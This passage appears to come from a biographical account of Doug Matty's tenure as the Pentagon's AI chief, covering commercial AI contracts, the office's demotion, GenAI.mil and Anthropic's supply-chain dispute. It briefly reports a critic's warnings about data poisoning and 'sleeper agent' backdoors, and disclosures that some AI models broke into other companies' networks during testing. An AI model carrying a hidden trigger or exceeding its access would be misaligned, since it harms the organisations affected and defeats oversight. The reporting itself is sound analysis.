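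The preference for commercial technology was not new. Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, had created the Defense Innovation Unit to bring commercial technology into the military. Members of Congress had long pushed for more commercial buying, and Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to expand it. The economic case for buying general AI models commercially is strong because developers can spread the cost of training over a very large customer base.

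Matty's position had shifted somewhat since his time in Pittsburgh, where he had wanted the Army to build its own expertise. In June 2025, the CDAO official who commented on the OpenAI deal called access to the companies' "top tier talent" critical. The contracts included briefings and seminars for military staff, which partly answers Matty's earlier concern, although the staff were learning to use models that only the companies could build.

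He had spoken more generally on June 25, when he opened a meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum in which 16 defense institutions from different countries compare their experience with AI. The CDAO (2025) quoted him as saying that the AI era in defense "is not coming—it's here", and that the question was no longer whether to adopt AI but "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically we will do so". He probably meant AI in general, since whether to adopt a particular tool still depends largely on testing.

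### The dispute over testing

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubted that anyone had properly assessed the four companies' models for military use. She told DefenseScoop that such assessments normally take much longer than the Pentagon had taken to award the contracts. The department had recently halved the staff of its operational testing office, which checks whether new equipment works under realistic conditions. Khlaaf thought, based on published evaluations, that the models would probably fail to meet the usual standards for critical military systems.

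Khlaaf considered commercial models a greater security risk than models built for the military. Commercial models are trained on huge amounts of text from the internet, where an adversary can plant misleading material. Someone could also hide a "sleeper agent" in a model, so that it behaves normally until a particular input triggers it. If the Pentagon trained a model further on secret data, an outsider might be able to recover some of that data by studying the model's answers.

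She also cited a recent incident where xAI's model, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". She attributed this to a change xAI had made to the model's standing instructions. To her, the incident showed that a supplier, or an adversary who gained access, could alter the output of a system the military relied on.

She also considered office work risky, because small errors can add up and reach the people who make operational decisions. Agents are especially prone to this problem. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time, with nobody correcting its mistakes, will complete a 20-step task without error only about two times in three.

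DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to establish that the models were trustworthy. An unnamed defense official replied by email that the Pentagon would assess "both the opportunities and risks" as part of the prototype work and was practicing risk management throughout. The official did not describe any tests done before the awards and declined to answer follow-up questions.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Joint AI Center, called the reply "a missed opportunity". He thought the official should have said that the CDAO would work with the companies on testing. He did not object to experiments, but before anyone used a model for operations, he wanted good evidence from both the government's own tests and the companies' that it was reliable. He also asked whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that store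 what a model has learned, because the government could do much more with those than with access to the model alone.

Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It said it carried out "rigorous safety testing", and cited an international certification for managing AI responsibly and rankings of how well its models resisted manipulation. None of these measures covered particular military tasks. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond.

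Khlaaf did not show that the models had gone untested, but the Pentagon gave no evidence that anyone had tested them for its purposes. The Pentagon's position is reasonable for judging how well a model does a particular job, since a prototype can test that. It is weaker on security, because an experiment risks leaking data as soon as it uses real military information. It also does not cover the general-purpose models that the CDAO was already offering to combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office through an Army system. Staff could use those models without waiting for the prototypes.

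Khlaaf returned to the subject in 2026, after The Intercept obtained the contracts. She said that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest, and she wanted independent assessments. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Without its own evidence, the Pentagon would struggle to tell when a company's forecast was wrong.

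### The TIME listing

TIME magazine named Matty one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025. According to *Congratulations to Doug Matty on Recognition* (Hill, 2025), the magazine cited his leadership of the CDAO and the July contracts. Hill directs a research institute at the University of Southern California that Matty had visited in 2022 to discuss graduate education for the Army. Hill described the contracts as an initiative "guided by Matty".

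Matty headed the office that signed all four contracts, but much of the groundwork dated from the time of Hicks and Plumb. The CDAO's staff had probably begun preparing the OpenAI agreement before he arrived, since it came so soon afterward. By mid-June they expected to announce the other partnerships within weeks. Matty could presumably have slowed or changed the plan, but he chose to go ahead.

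## Loss of the office's independence and Matty's departure, August 2025 to 2026

On August 14, 2025, a month after the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under the department's Research and Engineering office. Under Secretary Emil Michael runs that office and is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Matty had reported directly to Feinberg, who handles the department's daily management, but now reported to Michael.

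### What the order changed

DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon’s AI enterprise* reported that Michael's office received "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO, the Pentagon's usual phrase for full control of an organization. Matty kept the duties that the law gives the AI chief but lost rank and access. The CDAO has powers over policy, research and procurement, which the Pentagon normally divides among three under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’* (2025). That mixture is bound to cause disputes with those under secretaries. Matty could take a dispute to Feinberg himself before August, but afterward he presumably had to persuade Michael first.

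Feinberg also gave Michael the main decisions about the office's future. Michael had 60 days to write an AI strategy for the whole department and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders run operations. He also had to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, which sets out its powers. Matty's office had to supply the data, cost estimates and staffing figures. DefenseScoop and Breaking Defense quoted Feinberg's memo and an unnamed defense official about these assignments, but did not quote Matty.

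The official reason for the move was speed. Feinberg wanted AI strategy, development and use under one technology chief, and he wanted researchers to work more closely with the people who put systems into service. He also wanted to settle who would look after and pay for the large data platforms. On August 20, the CDAO (2025) said the move would "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation" and carry out the White House's AI Action Plan. The unnamed official promised that the change would add no layers of review.

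### The argument over the move

Within a week, Radha Plumb, Matty's predecessor, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, objected to putting the CDAO inside a research office. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025), they argued that the department already had plenty of successful pilots and that its problem was getting its people to use AI at scale. They said the move would signal to the military that AI "isn't ready for prime time" and would send the CDAO's tools and policies through the ordinary administrative and budget process, which had held up adoption before.

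Their main example was CJADC2, a program to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The CDAO led the program, and troops worked on it directly with engineers and senior Pentagon leaders. They had a first usable version in 18 months and deployed it worldwide six months later. Plumb and Horowitz also criticized the contracts that the CDAO had signed under Matty. They thought the department was "stuck in experimentation mode" with OpenAI and Anthropic, even for uses already shown to work. Heidy Khlaaf had made nearly the opposite complaint in July, when she doubted that anyone had tested the models enough.

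Others who, unlike Plumb, had never led the CDAO shared her concern. Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that taking away an office's direct line to top leaders sends the force a clear message: "This isn't a priority." He also noticed that Feinberg's memo left out the CDAO's work with the combatant commands, which had tested and used its products. But one unnamed former official thought the move could help if it made AI a normal part of the department's work. Horowitz told the same outlet that the result would depend on whether the services were already adopting AI fast enough to manage without a powerful central office.

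The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the change "an effective demotion". It compared the CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit, which had also reported to Research and Engineering for a time. Senior defense officials reportedly said that arrangement "impeded its influence", and Congress then required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. The report suggested that lawmakers could consider the same requirement for the CDAO. It said they could also ask the Government Accountability Office to study how different reporting lines affect the Pentagon's ability to field AI safely and quickly. The comparison is useful because it involves the same parent office, but it rests on officials' impressions rather than measured results.

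Andrew Mapes, by then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, answered the critics in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had let the office act faster and had made AI "more prominent". His most concrete example was a modest one, that the CDAO no longer had to maintain its own business office and could concentrate on delivering products. Mapes worked for Michael and gave no delivery times from before and after the change. Still, the Pentagon gave most of its workforce access to a commercial model within four months of the order, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI would go back to being a research project.

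### Staff losses

The CDAO had been losing people since before Matty arrived. In early May 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named five leaders who had left or were leaving, including those responsible for mission analytics, acquisition and the Global Information Dominance Experiments. One official described the office as "clearly in crisis". Some left under the Trump administration's workforce reduction programs, and others chose to go. The CDAO would not disclose how many had accepted the programs' offers to leave.

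The CDAO's Defense Digital Service lost nearly all its staff. The team had 14 people, and its director, Jennifer Hay, and 11 staff were resigning, according to The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*, which drew on reporting by Politico. Hay said her team had expected the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation, to call on its skills. Every employee Politico interviewed said they would have stayed if DOGE had not intervened. Hay planned to leave by May 1, so most of this loss dates from Matty's first days in the job or earlier.

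The cuts continued through the summer. The office closed the directorate of its own chief technology officer, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. A CDAO official said the closure had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff. Margie Palmieri, the principal deputy who had announced Matty's appointment, left in August. DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub* reported that the office's new leaders had not yet made their vision public.

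Advana is the program that most clearly suffered. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) reported the loss of nearly 60 percent of workers, apparently those modernizing Advana rather than staff across the whole CDAO. An unnamed official said the Pentagon had also cut contracted staff by 80 percent. The platform had more than 72,000 users by 2023 and was struggling to handle the load. The CDAO had planned to rebuild it through a ten-year, $15 billion contract open to several companies, but the department paused that plan in July 2025. Some officials said colleagues were already going back to phone calls and emails for data they used to find on the platform. The Pentagon replied that "claims of dysfunction are unfounded".

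In December, DefenseScoop asked Michael about Matty's status and the future of the office. Michael replied that the CDAO had once had great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left". He was describing the office's history rather than judging Matty, who had arrived only a month before him. Michael had joined the Pentagon on May 20 and said he knew most of that history only from the outside. His explanation may be right for some who left, but it does not fit the Digital Service staff, who blamed DOGE.

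Michael was trying to replace them. Vincent (2025) reported in *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale* that Michael and his team set aside time on weekly "recruiting Tuesdays" to contact and interview candidates. Michael said private companies could pay AI specialists far more, so he had to appeal to them with the mission and what they would learn.

### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, Michael announced GenAI.mil, a website that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) quoted him as saying that 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. The first model was a government version of Google's Gemini that staff could use with sensitive but unclassified information. Google Cloud (2025) listed uses such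 as summarizing policy handbooks, making project checklists and drafting risk assessments for operational planning.

The department said Gemini's answers were reliable because the system checked them against outside material. In this method, software searches documents or the web for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the user's question. This usually reduces invented answers, but the software can still find a poor passage, or the model can misread one. The department gave no error rates.

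The official accounts of who built GenAI.mil differ. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) credited the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it described as part of Research and Engineering. Google said the CDAO had selected Gemini, and the CDAO lists the launch as its own in a history of the office. These accounts are compatible if the cell still belonged to the CDAO, which was by then part of Research and Engineering. A CDAO (2025) organization chart from February, before Matty arrived, shows the cell inside the office.

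Plumb had created the cell in December 2024, so some of the groundwork was hers. Matty led the CDAO for the eight months before the launch, but neither the department nor Google mentioned him when announcing it, and his personal role in the project is unclear. It is also unclear how the project relates to the July 2025 contracts. Google held one of them, but when Michael previewed the rollout on December 8, he did not explain how the existing deals would support it.

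At the launch, Michael said the department had "very little to show" for the past five years of AI. That seems too harsh if Plumb and Horowitz are right about CJADC2. His claim about the size of the audience was better supported, since none of the CDAO's earlier products had reached nearly as many people.

### Departure for Golden Dome

Matty's departure became public on December 17, eight days after the launch. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort* reported that the department had notified Congress that week and that Mapes would lead the CDAO until it had a new chief. Neither that article nor Edwards's *Douglas Matty Leaving CDAO Post to Focus on Golden Dome* (2025) gave a reason for the move.

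Golden Dome is supposed to stop ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles. Edwards described a design with one satellite layer to detect and track missiles, and three ground layers with radars, interceptors and lasers. The administration expected to spend $175 billion and finish by 2028. According to the Department of War's *General Guetlein to Lead the Office of Golden Dome for America*, Gen. Michael Guetlein of the Space Force leads the project and reports directly to Feinberg. The CDAO also reported directly to the deputy secretary until August.

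DefenseScoop reported only that Matty would "support" Golden Dome, and no detailed public account of his duties seems to have appeared since. He began his Army career in air defense, and some of his later work is also relevant to the project. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, told a conference in February 2026 that it needed to combine data from missile-tracking satellites and automate the network linking sensors to weapons (Breaking Defense, 2026). Matty's team in Pittsburgh had worked on combining data on a much smaller scale, using reports from several sensors on a vehicle. Holmes also wanted to cut costs by changing how the Pentagon buys equipment, the subject of Matty's doctoral thesis. It is unknown whether he works on any of these things.

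### Cameron Stanley and the January 2026 strategy

The CDAO had no permanent chief for about a month. In January 2026, Hegseth appointed Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector. Hegseth also released an AI strategy with seven "pace-setting projects" for the CDAO to lead. If this was the strategy Feinberg had wanted within 60 days, Michael's office took about five months to produce it.

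GenAI.mil was the only one of the seven already public, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. Two others involved AI agents, which had been part of the OpenAI contract in 2025. Enterprise Agents would do office work. Agent Network would help with military decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). According to its own history, the CDAO launched Agent Network with the US military's Indo-Pacific Command and planned to deploy the first targeting agents within a year. The history does not say whose models the agents use.

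Hegseth also split Advana into three parts, one for financial management, one for the department's other data and one for shared software. Any part of the Pentagon that refused the CDAO's request for data now had seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, the office's new superior. This gave Stanley more power to get data than Matty had had, provided that Michael backed him. Hegseth said that Michael would brief him "face-to-face every day".

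The strategy put speed first. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reported that the CDAO had to set metrics for how quickly it deployed AI and report on them at least monthly. Hegseth said he would treat delays from testing, security approval and contracting as "operational risks", and a team in Michael's office could waive any requirement not set by law. In July 2025 the Pentagon had answered questions about untested models by promising to assess the risks during the prototype work. Six months later, Hegseth described testing mainly as a possible obstacle. He also announced that xAI's Grok, the model whose praise of Hitler had worried Khlaaf, would join GenAI.mil that month.

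### Anthropic and the limits on use

The 2025 contracts did not settle how far the companies could restrict military use of their models. Hegseth said in January that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

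Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the new wording. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". On March 6, less than eight months after Matty's office announced Anthropic's award, the chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

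Anthropic sued, and on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A federal court in California had ruled against the Pentagon on a parallel designation.

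On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also said Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

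The confrontation came after Matty had left, and none of these accounts links him to it. His office had signed with four companies that had different policies on military use. This was workable as long as the Pentagon accepted the differences.

### The Super Intelligence Office

The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026. In the announcement, carried by Newsroom America, Stanley said that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". Matty's office had bought prototypes from the four companies. The renamed office still runs the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, the part of Advana that holds the department's non-financial data. Use of Maven grew quickly during 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered the office to make it a formal program of record, which normally makes a program's funding more secure.

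Whether Michael's recruiting has rebuilt the staff is less clear. In late November, Vincent found that the office's new website named only two leaders, Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions had listed many more. The Pentagon would not confirm who was running Maven. An unnamed source said that Col. Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's director, less than four months after DefenseScoop reported her appointment. The source also said that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that reorganizing was normal but that who runs a program like Maven "isn't a minor detail".
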